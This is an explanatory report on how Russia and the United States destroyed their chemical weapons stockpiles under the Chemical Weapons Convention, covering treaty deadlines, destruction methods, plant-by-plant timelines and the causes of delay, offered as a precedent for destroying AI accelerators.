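# Destroying the Russian and American chemical weapons stockpiles: deadlines, costs and what they imply for AI accelerators

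## What did the Chemical Weapons Convention require, and by when?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires states that own them to destroy them. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva, it opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspection body in The Hague, oversees the destruction.

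Eight states declared stockpiles to the OPCW, and two of them, Russia and the United States, held about 94 per cent of the total by weight. The treaty gave them ten years. Russia finished in September 2017, after twenty years, and the United States in July 2023, after twenty-six. In remarks published by the U.S. Department of War, William LaPlante, a senior Pentagon official, said this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of a whole category of declared weapons of mass destruction. The two programmes are therefore an obvious precedent for any agreement to destroy another class of equipment, such as AI accelerators, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models.

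### What counts as a chemical weapon

Article II of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them), munitions designed to harm people by releasing those chemicals, and equipment designed specifically for use with such munitions. Each counts as a chemical weapon on its own, so the definition covers both an empty shell built for sarin and a tank of sarin with no shell.

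Under the Convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protective research, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for filling bombs. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the drafters chose this broad wording to cover agents that had not yet been invented. The definition excludes ordinary artillery, even guns that could fire chemical shells, so armies did not have to destroy them.

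Specialists call the toxic chemical in a weapon the agent and the device that carries it the munition. The main kinds of agent in the big stockpiles were nerve agents such as sarin and VX, which attack the nervous system, and blister agents such as mustard and lewisite, which burn the skin and lungs. A state can store agent in bulk, in tanks and large containers, or load it into shells, rockets, bombs and mortar rounds. Destroying bulk agent is mostly a chemical problem. Destroying loaded munitions also means handling contaminated metal and, usually, explosives, because most munitions hold a charge to scatter the agent and rockets also contain propellant.

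Most of the destruction work involved small items. By the end of 2014, seven states had declared about 72,500 tonnes of chemicals in 8,270,362 munitions and containers, according to OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2014* (2015). The average was under nine kilograms of chemicals per item, though that figure combines small shells with large tanks.

### Who declared what

Each state had to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of the Convention entering into force for that state, including where they were and the amount and form of each chemical. It also had to submit a general plan for destroying them, with cost estimates and a list of possible obstacles. The declared stockpiles totalled 72,304 tonnes, excluding the steel around the chemicals, according to OPCW (2023), which was published when the last of them had been destroyed.

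Russia's share was 39,967 tonnes of agent, according to *Celebrating a milestone*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) note on the end of the Russian programme. The stocks, held at seven arsenals, included VX, sarin, soman, mustard, lewisite and some phosgene.

The American figure needs more care, because published accounts mix tonnes (1,000 kg) with US tons (about 907 kg), and what the country had in 1990 with what it declared in 1997. The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022) puts the 1990 arsenal at 31,500 US tons. The association's guide, *Chemical Weapons*, lists the American declaration as 28,577 tonnes, which is the 1990 figure converted to tonnes. But the guide also records that the US Army burned 1,436 tonnes before the treaty took effect, so the country cannot still have had 28,577 tonnes to declare.

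The treaty's percentages are best calculated from the inspectors' figure of 27,770 tonnes. OPCW (2024) reports that it verified the destruction of 27,769.831 tonnes of American weapons in the treaty's main category, which was all the United States had declared in that category. That is about 30,600 US tons, consistent with the Pentagon's rough figure of "more than 30,000 tons". The older totals give about 630 tonnes less (28,577 minus 1,436). They were probably estimates, and the United States kept correcting its declaration, amending it six times in 2023 alone.

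The other six possessor states had small stockpiles by comparison, and the public figures for them are rougher. One asked the OPCW to keep its name secret and appears in the reports only as "a State Party", but it is widely agreed to be South Korea. The encyclopaedia article *Chemical weapon proliferation* gives 1,044 tonnes of mustard for India, slightly above the Arms Control Association's range. The figure of 23 tonnes often given for Libya leaves out a much larger quantity of less dangerous chemicals.

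| State | Declared stockpile, in tonnes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 39,967 | SIPRI |
| United States | 27,770 (main category only) | OPCW |
| Libya | 26 in the main category, about 1,400 of other chemicals | OPCW, the second figure worked out from its percentages |
| Syria | 1,308 | Arms Control Association |
| India | 500 to 1,000, or 1,044 | Arms Control Association; *Chemical weapon proliferation* |
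| Unnamed state (South Korea) | 500 to 1,000 | Arms Control Association |
| Albania | 16 | Arms Control Association |
| Iraq | Remnants, with no weight in the OPCW total | OPCW |

### Before the treaty

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical weapons in war but not making or storing them, and the United States and the Soviet Union both built up huge stocks during the Cold War.

Congress ordered the destruction of the American stockpile more than a decade before the Convention took effect. Public Law 99-145, of 8 November 1985, required the Army to destroy its existing lethal agents and munitions by 30 September 1994. Many accounts, including the Pentagon's, date the order to 1986. The law did not cover the newer binary weapons, which keep two components apart until firing, and it required nothing of Moscow in return. Congress postponed the deadline to 1997 before the two governments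 reached their first agreement on the subject.

That agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September 1989. It set up a test of whether two governments that distrusted each other could exchange figures on their stockpiles and check them, and no weapons were destroyed under it. *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), a background note on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, describes it as an American proposal meant to ease the way to a global ban. In the first phase, finished in 1990, the two sides exchanged general data and made reciprocal visits. In the second, in 1994, they exchanged more detailed data and each carried out five inspections, according to an FAS summary.

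In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev went further and agreed to destroy chemical weapons. According to the text at FAS, both countries were to stop producing chemical weapons once the agreement entered into force, begin destroying their stocks by the end of 1992, destroy at least half by the end of 1999, and hold no more than 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. The American Presidency Project's *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Chemical Weapons Destruction Agreement*, a White House fact sheet, also lists yearly exchanges of data and on-site inspections during and after destruction.

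Both sides would have had the same ceiling, so the Soviet Union, with its larger stockpile, would have had to give up about 35,000 tonnes and the United States about 23,600. Bush had proposed the previous September that both arsenals fall to about a fifth of the American level, according to the National Security Archive's *Chemical Weapons Destruction Agreement*, a US briefing note.

American agencies disagreed about how much the Soviets had. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Pentagon estimated 75,000 tons, while Soviet officials said publicly that they had less than 50,000 and reportedly told the Americans about 40,000. Inspectors could measure what went into the destruction plant, but a state could still hide any weapons it had not declared. The Convention has the same problem because its percentages and tonnages are all based on what a state declares.

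Neither accord led to much destruction on the Soviet side, and the Arms Control Association dates the start of Russia's destruction effort to 2000. But according to SIPRI, what the two countries learned from each other in those years partly shaped how states declare their weapons to the OPCW and how the OPCW checks their destruction.

### What a state had to do to its weapons

The Convention replaced the 5,000-tonne ceiling with zero. Its articles state the duty to destroy, and a Verification Annex with the same legal force sets out the detailed rules. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of that text, defines destruction in two parts. The chemicals must be converted in an "essentially irreversible" way into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons. The munitions and other devices must be made unusable as such in an "irreversible" way, without the qualifier "essentially".

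The word "essentially" is presumably there because determined chemists can rebuild almost any molecule from simpler ones. The practical test is therefore whether the leftovers are useful to a weapon maker. Draining a shell and storing the agent in a tank would fail that test, even if the shell became harmless.

The convention prohibits destroying chemical weapons by dumping them in any body of water, burying them on land, or burning them in an open pit. All three methods are quick and cheap, and governments had used them before. But a state may choose not to apply the declaration and destruction rules to weapons it had already buried on its own territory before 1977 and has left there, or dumped at sea before 1985. Separate rules cover weapons made before 1925, deteriorated ones made from 1925 to 1946, and those that one country abandoned on another's soil.

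Apart from the three bans, the convention lets each state choose its own destruction method, and Russia and the United States chose differently. Each state must use a designated plant that is properly designed and equipped, and must run it so that inspectors can confirm the result.

Article IV also required states to give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment, and to follow their own national standards for safety and emissions. The treaty did not guarantee that states could meet its deadline under those standards. In a country with strict permits and active courts, complying with domestic law could mean destroying weapons more slowly than the Convention required.

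Under Article IV, paragraph 16, each state must pay to destroy its weapons and to have the OPCW verify their storage and destruction, unless the organisation's Executive Council (a governing body of member states) decides otherwise. Other countries were allowed to help, and Russia made clear in 1997 that it would need them to.

### The timetable

How fast a state had to work depended on what it was destroying. The annex sorts weapons into three categories:

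- Category 1 is weapons based on the chemicals in the treaty's Schedule 1, a list that includes sarin, VX, mustard and lewisite, together with their parts and components.
- Category 2 is weapons based on any other chemical, such as phosgene.
- Category 3 is unfilled munitions and devices, and equipment designed for use with chemical weapons.

States had to start destroying Category 2 and 3 weapons within a year of joining and finish within five years, destroying an equal share each year. Category 1 weapons were harder to deal with and made up nearly all of the total, at 70,494 of the 72,304 tonnes. A state had two years to finish testing its first plant for destroying them and begin work, and then had to meet four more deadlines.

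| Deadline | Years after entry into force | Minimum share of Category 1 destroyed | Russia, tonnes | United States, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2000 | 3 | 1% | 400 | 278 |
| 29 April 2002 | 5 | 20% | 7,993 | 5,554 |
| 29 April 2004 | 7 | 45% | 17,985 | 12,496 |
| 29 April 2007 | 10 | 100% | 39,967 | 27,770 |

The tonnages are running totals. The ten years ran from the day the Convention took effect, regardless of when a state joined. A state that joined after 2007 had to destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", in an order that the Executive Council would set. Any state could destroy its weapons faster than required.

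Under the schedule, states could reach the seven-year deadline with 55 per cent of their stockpiles left to destroy in the final three years. For Russia, that was about 22,000 tonnes, or some 7,300 tonnes a year. In 2014, when five Russian plants were running, inspectors verified the destruction of 4,084 tonnes worldwide. A state could therefore meet the early deadlines and still be far from finishing on time.

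### Why the order was staged

The annex sets intermediate deadlines rather than a single date, and the first reason it gives is "undiminished security during the destruction period". A government that destroyed its arsenal in two years while its rival took ten would be exposed for eight years. With shared intermediate deadlines, each side could see whether the other was keeping up before giving up much of its own stock.

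This also explains the small first step. One per cent is militarily trivial, but to destroy even 278 or 400 tonnes a state needs a working plant, trained staff and inspectors on site. The annex refers to building confidence early and gaining experience gradually, and a small first batch does both at little risk. It also refers to rules that apply whatever a stockpile contains and whatever destruction method its owner chooses. Percentages by weight meet that aim fairly well, though imperfectly, because a tonne in a tank counts the same as a tonne spread over a few hundred rockets.

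The annex bases the whole order of destruction on the principle of "levelling out", which it does not define. One way to level out is for each state to destroy the same share of its own stockpile at each stage, so that the larger possessor destroys more tonnes and the gap between the two closes. Russia declared about 12,200 tonnes more than the United States. That difference would have fallen to 9,800 tonnes when both had destroyed 20 per cent, to 6,700 at 45 per cent, and to zero at the end. The ratio between the stockpiles would have stayed at roughly 1.4 to 1 until the last stage, so neither country would have gained relative to the other by complying.

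### Room for delay

Under the annex, a state that expected to miss an intermediate deadline could request an extension at least 180 days beforehand, giving its reasons and a plan for catching up. The Executive Council would make a recommendation, and the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, would decide. An extension changed only that deadline, not the final ten-year one, and the state still had to reach the full cumulative total by the next deadline.

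To extend the ten-year deadline, a state had to submit a separate request within nine years of entry into force, by 29 April 2006. It had to propose a length, explain the delay in detail and submit a plan for the time remaining. If the Conference agreed, the Executive Council would set conditions, and the state would have to report its progress every 90 days. The extension had to be as short as possible and could not run past 29 April 2012, fifteen years after entry into force. The annex has no procedure for extending the deadline further, and both Russia and the United States still had weapons in storage on that date.

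## How is a chemical weapon destroyed?

Enough heat or the right reagent breaks down a chemical agent. It is harder to remove the agent from the weapon without an explosion or a leak, and to deal with the waste afterwards. These technical problems caused part of the delay.

### Why taking a munition apart is harder than making it

A weapons factory can add agent and explosives to clean casings in a safe order, but a destruction plant has to start with the finished weapon, decades later. The weapon may contain a sensitive fuze that sets off a booster, which sets off a larger charge, the burster, which splits the casing and scatters the agent (Pearson and Magee, 2002, *Critical evaluation of proven chemical weapon destruction technologies*). Kingston Reif, a Pentagon official, said in a 2023 briefing that the weapons "were not designed to be taken apart" (Department of Defense, *Senior Officials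 Host Media Roundtable*). Valery Kapashin, the head of the Russian programme, made a similar point in The Moscow Times' *Russia Begins Final Stretch of Chemical Weapons Disposal at Leonidovka*. Russia left until last the munitions that combined agent and explosives.

Age makes this worse, and OPCW (2025) lists ageing and leaking munitions among the main challenges of destruction. Manufacturers never needed agent to be pure, and after 40 years in storage nobody can be sure what a given shell contains. Mustard is especially difficult because it thickens into a gel or a solid. At Johnston Atoll, a Pacific island where the US Army built its first full destruction plant, machines could drain on average only 60 per cent of the mustard from about 50,000 shells, according to Pearson and Magee. Some of the mustard also foamed up and contaminated the equipment when the machines pulled out the tube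 holding the burster. The operators gave up on draining another 45,000 mustard-filled mortar rounds and processed them full.

Delaying destruction is also risky, because stored weapons can leak. The National Research Council's *Review of International Technologies for Destruction of Recovered Chemical Warfare Materiel* (2006) reports that several hundred stored American weapons and containers leaked between 1990 and 2000, and that the worst leak released 78 gallons (about 295 litres) of mustard. It also reports that the first two destruction plants had three confirmed releases over 12 years of operation, amounting to a few drops. These figures suggest that every extra year spent making destruction safer added to the risk from storage.

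### Incineration

Five of the nine American stockpile sites burned their weapons: Johnston Atoll, Tooele in Utah, Anniston in Alabama, Umatilla in Oregon and Pine Bluff in Arkansas. Aberdeen in Maryland and Newport in Indiana had only bulk agent, with no munitions to open, and neutralised it, according to the National Academies' *Initial Closure Planning for the Blue Grass and Pueblo Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot Plants* (2020).

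At the incineration plants, munitions with explosives first went into a room strong enough to contain a blast. Fans kept the air pressure inside lower than outside, so air leaked in rather than out, and the exhaust passed through six charcoal filters in a row. Machines punched holes in the thin walls of rockets and mines and drained them. Artillery shells have thick steel walls, so the machines instead removed the explosive parts and then pulled out the burster tube to reach the agent.

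The pieces then went to three different furnaces:

- a liquid incinerator for the drained agent;
- a rotary kiln for explosives and small metal parts;
- a metal parts furnace for empty shells and containers, which also burned off any agent still stuck inside.

Separating the material let engineers design each furnace for one kind of load. Each furnace had a second combustion chamber, followed by scrubbers, filters and activated carbon that cleaned the gas. The gas needed cleaning because burning turns the fluorine in sarin and the chlorine in mustard into acid gases, and can produce traces of dioxins. If the main chamber of the liquid incinerator fell below 1,400 °C, the controls cut off the flow of agent. At Johnston Atoll the required destruction rate for sarin and VX was 99.99999 per cent, so at most one gram could leave the stack for every ten tonnes burned. The process leaves scrap metal,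 used scrubbing liquid and spent carbon.

How fast the plants destroyed weapons depended heavily on how often they stopped. The National Research Council describes long periods of downtime, usually after an incident. Johnston Atoll destroyed about 2,030 US tons from 1990 to 2000, or roughly 200 a year. Gelled mustard also shifted work from the liquid incinerator to the metal parts furnace.

The Army looked at a technique called cryofracture as a way to avoid disassembling munitions. Robots dip a munition in liquid nitrogen until the steel turns brittle, a press cracks it open, and everything goes into a single kiln. Pearson and Magee cite two reviews to explain why the technique didn't catch on. Reviewers objected in 1989 that the aluminium casings of rockets get tougher in the cold, and that nobody could control the size of the explosive fragments. A second panel concluded in 1991 that switching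 would save neither time nor money.

### Neutralisation and microbes at Pueblo

After local opposition, Congress required alternatives to incineration for the last two sites, Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky. The programme that ran both sites, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives (ACWA), chose to neutralise most of the agent.

Pueblo had 2,613 US tons of mustard in about 780,000 shells and mortar rounds, according to PEO ACWA's *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026). That is about three kilograms each. Robots took the explosives out of the shells, drained the mustard and washed the casings, which a furnace then decontaminated. The plant sent nearly a million uncontaminated bursters and fuzes to Anniston, where another unit destroyed them.

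The drained mustard went into a reactor with hot water and caustic. Pure mustard turns into thiodiglycol, while old, impure mustard produces a more complex mixture. The resulting liquid, called hydrolysate, is much less toxic than mustard, but thiodiglycol can be used to make mustard. Neutralisation alone therefore does not satisfy the treaty's requirement of an "essentially irreversible" change.

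Pueblo treated hydrolysate in a large version of a sewage works. Once laboratory staff had cleared a batch, microbes grown from local sewage digested the thiodiglycol and other organic chemicals in it. The plant reused the water and sent the remaining salt cake to landfill. It also shipped some hydrolysate to a hazardous waste plant near Port Arthur, Texas, according to PEO ACWA's *Pueblo Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026).

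A plant like this can run only as fast as its slowest stage, and a fault in any stage can stop the rest. Pueblo's main plant opened in September 2016 and was idle from September 2017 to June 2018. But it was quick once it worked. Between December 2020 and July 2022 the site destroyed 383,418 shells of 105mm calibre, nearly all of them in the main plant, at an average of about 650 a day including weekends and stoppages.

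### Blue Grass and the reactor it never used

Blue Grass had less agent than Pueblo but a more varied stock. Its 101,764 munitions held 523 US tons of mustard, sarin and VX, and over two-thirds of them were M55 rockets. The first steps for destroying the nerve agents resembled Pueblo's. Machines opened and drained the munitions, and reactors mixed the agent with hot water and caustic. After analysts confirmed that the agent was gone, pumps moved the hydrolysate to holding tanks, according to the Garrard Central Record's *Blue Grass Plant Completes First Munitions Destruction Campaign*. The plant heated the metal to more than 1,000 °F (about 540 °C) and sent it for recycling.

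The National Academies noted that this hydrolysate also contained chemicals that the Convention controls, so its treatment was subject to treaty oversight. ACWA planned to treat it by supercritical water oxidation. Water becomes supercritical above 374 °C and 221 bar (about 220 times normal atmospheric pressure), as the National Academies' *Interim Design Assessment for the Blue Grass Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot Plant* (2005) explains. Organic waste and oxygen mix thoroughly in supercritical water and react within seconds, leaving mostly carbon dioxide, water and salts.

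ACWA installed three of these units. Each was meant to process 1,000 pounds (454 kg) of hydrolysate an hour, but most of that was water and waste from the explosives. According to the Army report *Super-Critical Water Oxidation Special Study* (Pusey 2023), an hour's feed contained the waste from only 21.4 pounds of sarin. The sarin rockets held 277 US tons of sarin, so three units running day and night would have needed about 360 days to process the waste from those rockets alone. Each reactor also needed a new liner about every 300 hours.

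Operators recorded 103 shutdowns during testing between December 2019 and mid-February 2020, but only 14 in the second half of March. On 8 April a pump broke because of a badly tightened stud. ACWA abandoned the system that August and sent the hydrolysate by truck to be burned at a licensed plant elsewhere, although opponents of incineration had kept furnaces out of Kentucky's own plant.

Officials have given different reasons for the decision. Candace Coyle, who managed the project, said in WEKU's *Chemicals At Blue Grass Army Depot To Be Trucked Out* (2020) that too much hydrolysate would have had to be stored before the system was ready. Michael Abaie, the head of ACWA, told reporters in 2023 that the system was less safe than intended. Pusey says engineers had dealt with the safety problems, and attributes the decision to the treaty deadline. He was studying how to reuse the equipment,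 so he had some reason to present it well. But the capacity figures support him and Coyle, because the reactors had so little spare capacity that they could easily have delayed everything upstream.

### A worked example: the Blue Grass rockets

The last big job at Blue Grass was 51,740 M55 rockets filled with sarin. Machines had to separate each warhead from its motor, punch it and drain it. They began on 6 July 2022. At the end of August they were averaging only 38 rockets a day, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022). Engineers were still adjusting the robots, and scans showed that some rockets had corrosion, excess grease, cracked bursters or the wrong dimensions.

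The plant stopped briefly to make changes, and its average then rose to 128 rockets a day. By 31 December it had destroyed 17,743 rockets and had 33,997 left. The United States had committed to finishing by 30 September 2023, 273 days later, which required about 124 a day. At the August rate, the work would have lasted until June 2025. At 128 a day, it would finish around 23 September 2023, a week early.

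A week was a small margin, and the remaining rockets were getting worse, so ACWA prepared a second route for the riskiest ones. Workers would cut off the motors in a nearby storage bunker and send the warheads, still full, to a detonation chamber. ACWA had destroyed the last rocket by 7 July 2023, which implies an average of about 180 a day across all routes over the final six months.

Some waste remained after the rockets were destroyed. The unit at Anniston was still destroying rocket motors in April 2025, and ACWA finished disposing of the drained warheads, which still had traces of agent, on 11 September 2025.

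### Detonation chambers and the permit at Pueblo

A static detonation chamber destroys munitions without draining them first. A conveyor carries the whole munition into a sealed, very hot vessel, where the heat sets off or burns the explosive and destroys the agent. Other equipment cleans the gas, and the scrap metal can be recycled. Blue Grass used this method for its mustard shells, whose agent had solidified, and Pueblo installed three chambers, mainly for its 97,106 mortar rounds.

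Each chamber at Pueblo could in principle take 12 mortar rounds an hour, but Colorado's environmental regulator, which had never licensed this kind of unit, allowed only six an hour during testing. KUNC's *Static detonation chambers likely to be used to destroy Colorado's final chemical weapons* (2022) describes these "trial burns", in which a team measured pollutants in the exhaust, including mercury. The state then let the plant run at half the tested rate, one chamber at a time, and raised the limit as it approved the results.

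The table draws on the acquisition report and the Arms Control Association's *Colorado Chemical Weapon Stockpile Site on Target to Meet Destruction Deadline* (2022). The daily figures assume the plant ran 20 hours a day, which was typical that July.

| Stage | Rounds an hour per chamber | Chambers at once | Maximum a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design capacity | 12 | 3 | 720 |
| After the trial burns, spring 2022 | 3 | 1 | 60 |
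| July 2022 | 5 in one, 3 in another | 2 | 160 |
| From September 2022 | 4 | 3 | 240 |
| Full tested rate, expected in early 2023 | 6 | 3 | 360 |

The sources give slightly different figures for the middle stage, when the limit was 75 per cent of the tested rate, or 4.5 an hour. One figure seems to be rounded up and the other down.

Destroying the mortar rounds at 60 a day would have taken more than four years. Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Seeks to Speed Chemical Weapons Destruction*, warned that this pace could delay completion of the whole American programme past September 2023. Actual output was also below the permitted maximum, at about 100 rounds a day in July and 167 in December.

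ACWA's solution was to process some mortar rounds in the main plant as well, using new machines that sucked out the mustard. This also needed approval, so the plant first tested 60 rounds and reported the results, then needed the state's permission for another 400. At the end of 2022 the two routes together averaged 186 rounds a day. With roughly 72,000 rounds left, meeting the deadline required about 264 a day. Pueblo finished on 22 June 2023, so it must have averaged over 400 a day in the last six months.

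For most of 2022, the permit limited the chambers to a third of their design capacity or less, and buying more chambers would not by itself have removed that limit. The regulator had good reason to be careful with an unfamiliar process.

### The Russian two-stage method

Russia also neutralised its nerve agents, but with organic reagents instead of hot water and caustic. In the process the National Research Council describes, sarin and soman react with ethanolamine for an hour at 110 °C, while VX and its Russian variant react with a different solution for half an hour. Operators then mix the product with hot bitumen, the tar used in road building, and heat it further. The solvents boil off, and the rest sets into a solid for burial or long-term storage.

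Russian and American scientists tested this two-stage process together in the 1990s. They reported that the first stage destroyed 99.9 per cent of the agent and both stages together more than 99.999 per cent. The first stage alone would leave a kilogram of agent per tonne, so the second stage destroyed agent as well as packaging the waste. The scientists judged the reactions irreversible and found the solid only slightly toxic to rats. They did not measure the toxicity of the liquid that boiled off.

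The drawback of this method is the amount of waste it produces. Each kilogram of VX produces about three kilograms of solid, and each kilogram of sarin or soman produces five to seven. Nerve agents made up 79 per cent of Russia's stockpile, and treating all of them this way would have left between 95,000 and 220,000 tonnes of bitumen to store. The council was worried about chemicals leaching out of it.

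This may be why Russia did not rely on bitumen everywhere, although the council wrote before the nerve agent plants opened and could describe only the plan. A later account, The Interpreter's *Procedure for Destroying Chemical Weapons*, describes the second stage as baking the residue in an oven at up to 1,000 °C, which leaves less solid waste but again requires equipment to clean the gases.

Lewisite needed separate treatment because it contains arsenic, which no chemical process can destroy. Russia broke it down with a caustic solution. At Gorny, its first plant, Russia used the same equipment for 622 tonnes of mustard to save money and meet the treaty's 1 per cent deadline. The mustard became 1,260 tonnes of hydrolysate, which went into drums.

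Plant capacity also limited the Russian method. The planned nerve agent plant at Shchuch'ye was to process 1,200 tonnes a year at full size, so it would have needed about 26 years to destroy all of Russia's nerve agents on its own. One way to go faster was to break down the agent inside the munition. *Method of destruction of chemical ammunition, equipped with phosphoroorganic chemical agents* (2009), a Russian patent, describes opening the threaded plug in the casing, adding the reagent, resealing the munition and storing it while the agent breaks down. Thousands of munitions can react at once, and workers don't have to drain live agent first. They still have to empty the casings afterwards and decontaminate the metal. *Optimization of Technology for Performing Liquidation Measures at Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2020) reports an experiment at three Russian plants that tested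 whether their existing furnaces could decontaminate the casings.

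## Why did the United States need until 2023?

The United States began destroying its weapons about a decade before Russia and had fewer of them, yet it finished almost six years later. The incinerators, which burned most of the stockpile, finished in January 2012 instead of in 1994 as planned. The last tenth, in Colorado and Kentucky, took another eleven years because Congress had halted the incinerators there before anyone had a proven alternative.

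### The 1994 deadline and Johnston Atoll

The law of November 1985 gave the Army less than nine years to design, build and run plants that would destroy about 31,000 US tons of agent. Congress later moved the deadline to 2004, then to 2017, and finally to the end of 2023.

The Army chose incineration partly because of its own experience with neutralisation. It had neutralised nearly 4,200 US tons of nerve agent between 1973 and 1976, according to *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. But the process was hard to reproduce, and therefore hard to automate. In 1984 the National Research Council concluded that neutralisation also cost more and left more waste than burning. In 1988 the Army announced that it would burn the weapons at the sites where it stored them.

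The Army started with Johnston Atoll, where it began building a plant in 1985 and destroyed the first rockets in 1990. A 1988 law required the Army to prove the process there before it could begin trial runs at similar plants on the mainland. The tests lasted until 1993 and destroyed more than 40,000 munitions, but leftover explosive caught fire during them and damaged a conveyor belt. The Secretary of Defense certified the tests as successful in August 1993. By then, the original deadline for destroying the whole stockpile was thirteen months away, and the Army had not yet opened a full-scale plant on the mainland.

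Testing one plant before opening the others was sensible, but the 1985 timetable had left no room for it.

### Why the Army built nine plants

The Army kept its chemical weapons at eight mainland depots and on Johnston Atoll. In 1986 it compared shipping them all to one plant, shipping them to two regional plants, and building a plant at every site. It chose the last, mainly because it thought moving the weapons would put more people at risk than destroying them on site.

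Moving the weapons to a single national plant would have taken 70 to 75 rail shipments of 136 railcars each, or 820 truck convoys. The rail routes covered about 13,000 miles and crossed 20 states. The Department of Health and Human Services said that preparing for accidents along these routes would be extremely difficult because few towns had the medical equipment. Thirteen states sent written comments on the Army's plan in 1988, and all but Kentucky opposed moving the weapons. Kentucky wanted its weapons taken elsewhere, and it became the last state to get rid of them.

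Congress banned shipments of chemical weapons to Blue Grass in 1986, and from 1991 it barred the Army from even studying how to move them. It also restricted the plants to destroying the stockpile and required the Army to dismantle them afterwards, so other work could not help cover their cost.

Moving the weapons may not have been too dangerous. In 1990 the Army moved more than 100,000 chemical munitions from West Germany to Johnston Atoll, and GAO records the move as a success. Al Mauroni, a former official in the Army's programme, argues that two or three regional plants would have been safe. In *Good Engineering and Good PR Couldn't Save the Army's Chemical Demilitarization Program* (2026), he blames local politics for ruling them out.

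But the Army expected nine plants operating at the same time to be faster than fewer plants, and in 1997 its target for finishing was 2004. GAO reported that at existing rates a single plant at Tooele could take until 2017, and two plants, at Tooele and Anniston, until 2010. Both dates are earlier than 2023, but they were probably too optimistic, as the estimates for nine plants certainly were.

The table shows what happened. The tonnages, in US tons, are the original amounts given in GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003).

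| Site | Agent, US tons | Main method | Began | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston Atoll, Pacific | 2,031 | Incineration | 1990 | November 2000 |
| Aberdeen, Maryland | 1,625 | Neutralisation | April 2003 | 2005 |
| Newport, Indiana | 1,269 | Neutralisation | 2005 | 2008 |
| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | 3,850 | Incineration | 2005 | 2010 |
| Anniston, Alabama | 2,254 | Incineration | 2003 | 2011 |
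| Umatilla, Oregon | 3,717 | Incineration | 2004 | 2011 |
| Tooele, Utah | 13,616 | Incineration | August 1996 | January 2012 |
| Pueblo, Colorado | 2,611 | Neutralisation | September 2016 | 22 June 2023 |
| Blue Grass, Kentucky | 523 | Neutralisation | June 2019 | 7 July 2023 |

Starting dates explain the order in which the plants finished better than the amount of agent does. Tooele had 26 times as much agent as Blue Grass but finished more than eleven years earlier. Only two of the nine plants had opened by the start of 2003, and one of them, Johnston Atoll, had already finished its work.

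### How states and neighbours slowed the incinerators

To build on site, the Army needed permission from eight state governments. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, states can run their own permit systems and set stricter rules than the federal ones. The Army needed a state permit before it started building a plant and the state's approval again before operating it. It also needed permits under the Clean Air Act.

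The Army's own risk assessment in 1994 found a high possibility that states would use these powers to delay or block incinerators. Yet its 1996 schedule for Anniston, Pine Bluff and Umatilla allowed only one to six months for delays of every kind, including construction problems.

That slack disappeared almost at once. The Army needed Alabama's permit by October 1996 to finish at Anniston by the end of 2004. By that autumn it expected the permit in March 1997, and Alabama's regulators said June or July. Between February and August 1996, the expected permit date slipped by nine months at Pine Bluff, ten at Pueblo and four at Umatilla. In Utah, approval to operate Tooele took 17 months longer than the Army had estimated in 1992.

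The states caused some of the delay. Defence officials complained that states changed the scope of their health studies when the work was well under way. Kentucky would not issue a permit unless the Army could show that no alternative to its method existed or could be developed, which is close to impossible to prove. But the Environmental Protection Agency replied that it had advised the Army to agree on methods with the states early. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the Army had low credibility with the public and had not dealt adequately with people's concerns.

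Those concerns were mostly about chimney emissions. Miller and Larson (1998) set out both sides in *U.S. Dilemmas in Meeting the CWC's Destruction Deadline*. The Army argued that burning destroyed the whole munition, explosives included, and was safer than leaving it in storage. Opponents replied that nobody could guarantee against a leak, and Peter DeFazio, a congressman from Oregon, called burning the agents "an incredibly dangerous business". In 1994 the Johnston Atoll plant had released 11.6 milligrams of nerve agent during maintenance. The amount was tiny, but Johnston Atoll is a remote island and the other plants would have neighbours.

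The best-known campaign came from Kentucky, where Craig Williams, a Vietnam veteran, led the Chemical Weapons Working Group, a coalition of people from communities near the depots. In 1996 it and other groups asked a federal court in Utah to stop the Tooele plant from opening. The judge refused, and the plant started that August. Lawsuits kept pressure on the Army, but permits seem to have delayed it more. When GAO listed the causes of recent delays in 2003, it named accidents, permits, emergency planning and funding, but not court orders.

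By early 1997 the Army had built two of its nine plants and destroyed 4 per cent of the stockpile. GAO concluded that cost and schedule depended largely on whether states and communities agreed with the disposal method, and that the Army could not accurately predict cost or schedule until they did. This is why better engineering alone did not fix the timetable.

Neutralisation did not end local opposition either. Aberdeen and Newport adopted it partly because their neighbours preferred it, and the National Research Council praised how the Army had involved them. But when the Army then proposed sending Newport's liquid waste to a site in Ohio, people there objected.

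### What the auditors found after 2001

In September 2001 the Pentagon replaced its schedule with a far slower one. By then it had experience from two plants, and it admitted that the old dates were based on engineers' optimism. Regulators had set lower processing rates than the Army had assumed. Switching a plant from one agent or munition to another also took longer, because workers had to decontaminate the building, change the machines and retrain. For the first time, the Pentagon's cost analysts allowed for the chance that individual steps would overrun.

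The table compares the two plans in GAO's 2003 report with the actual results.

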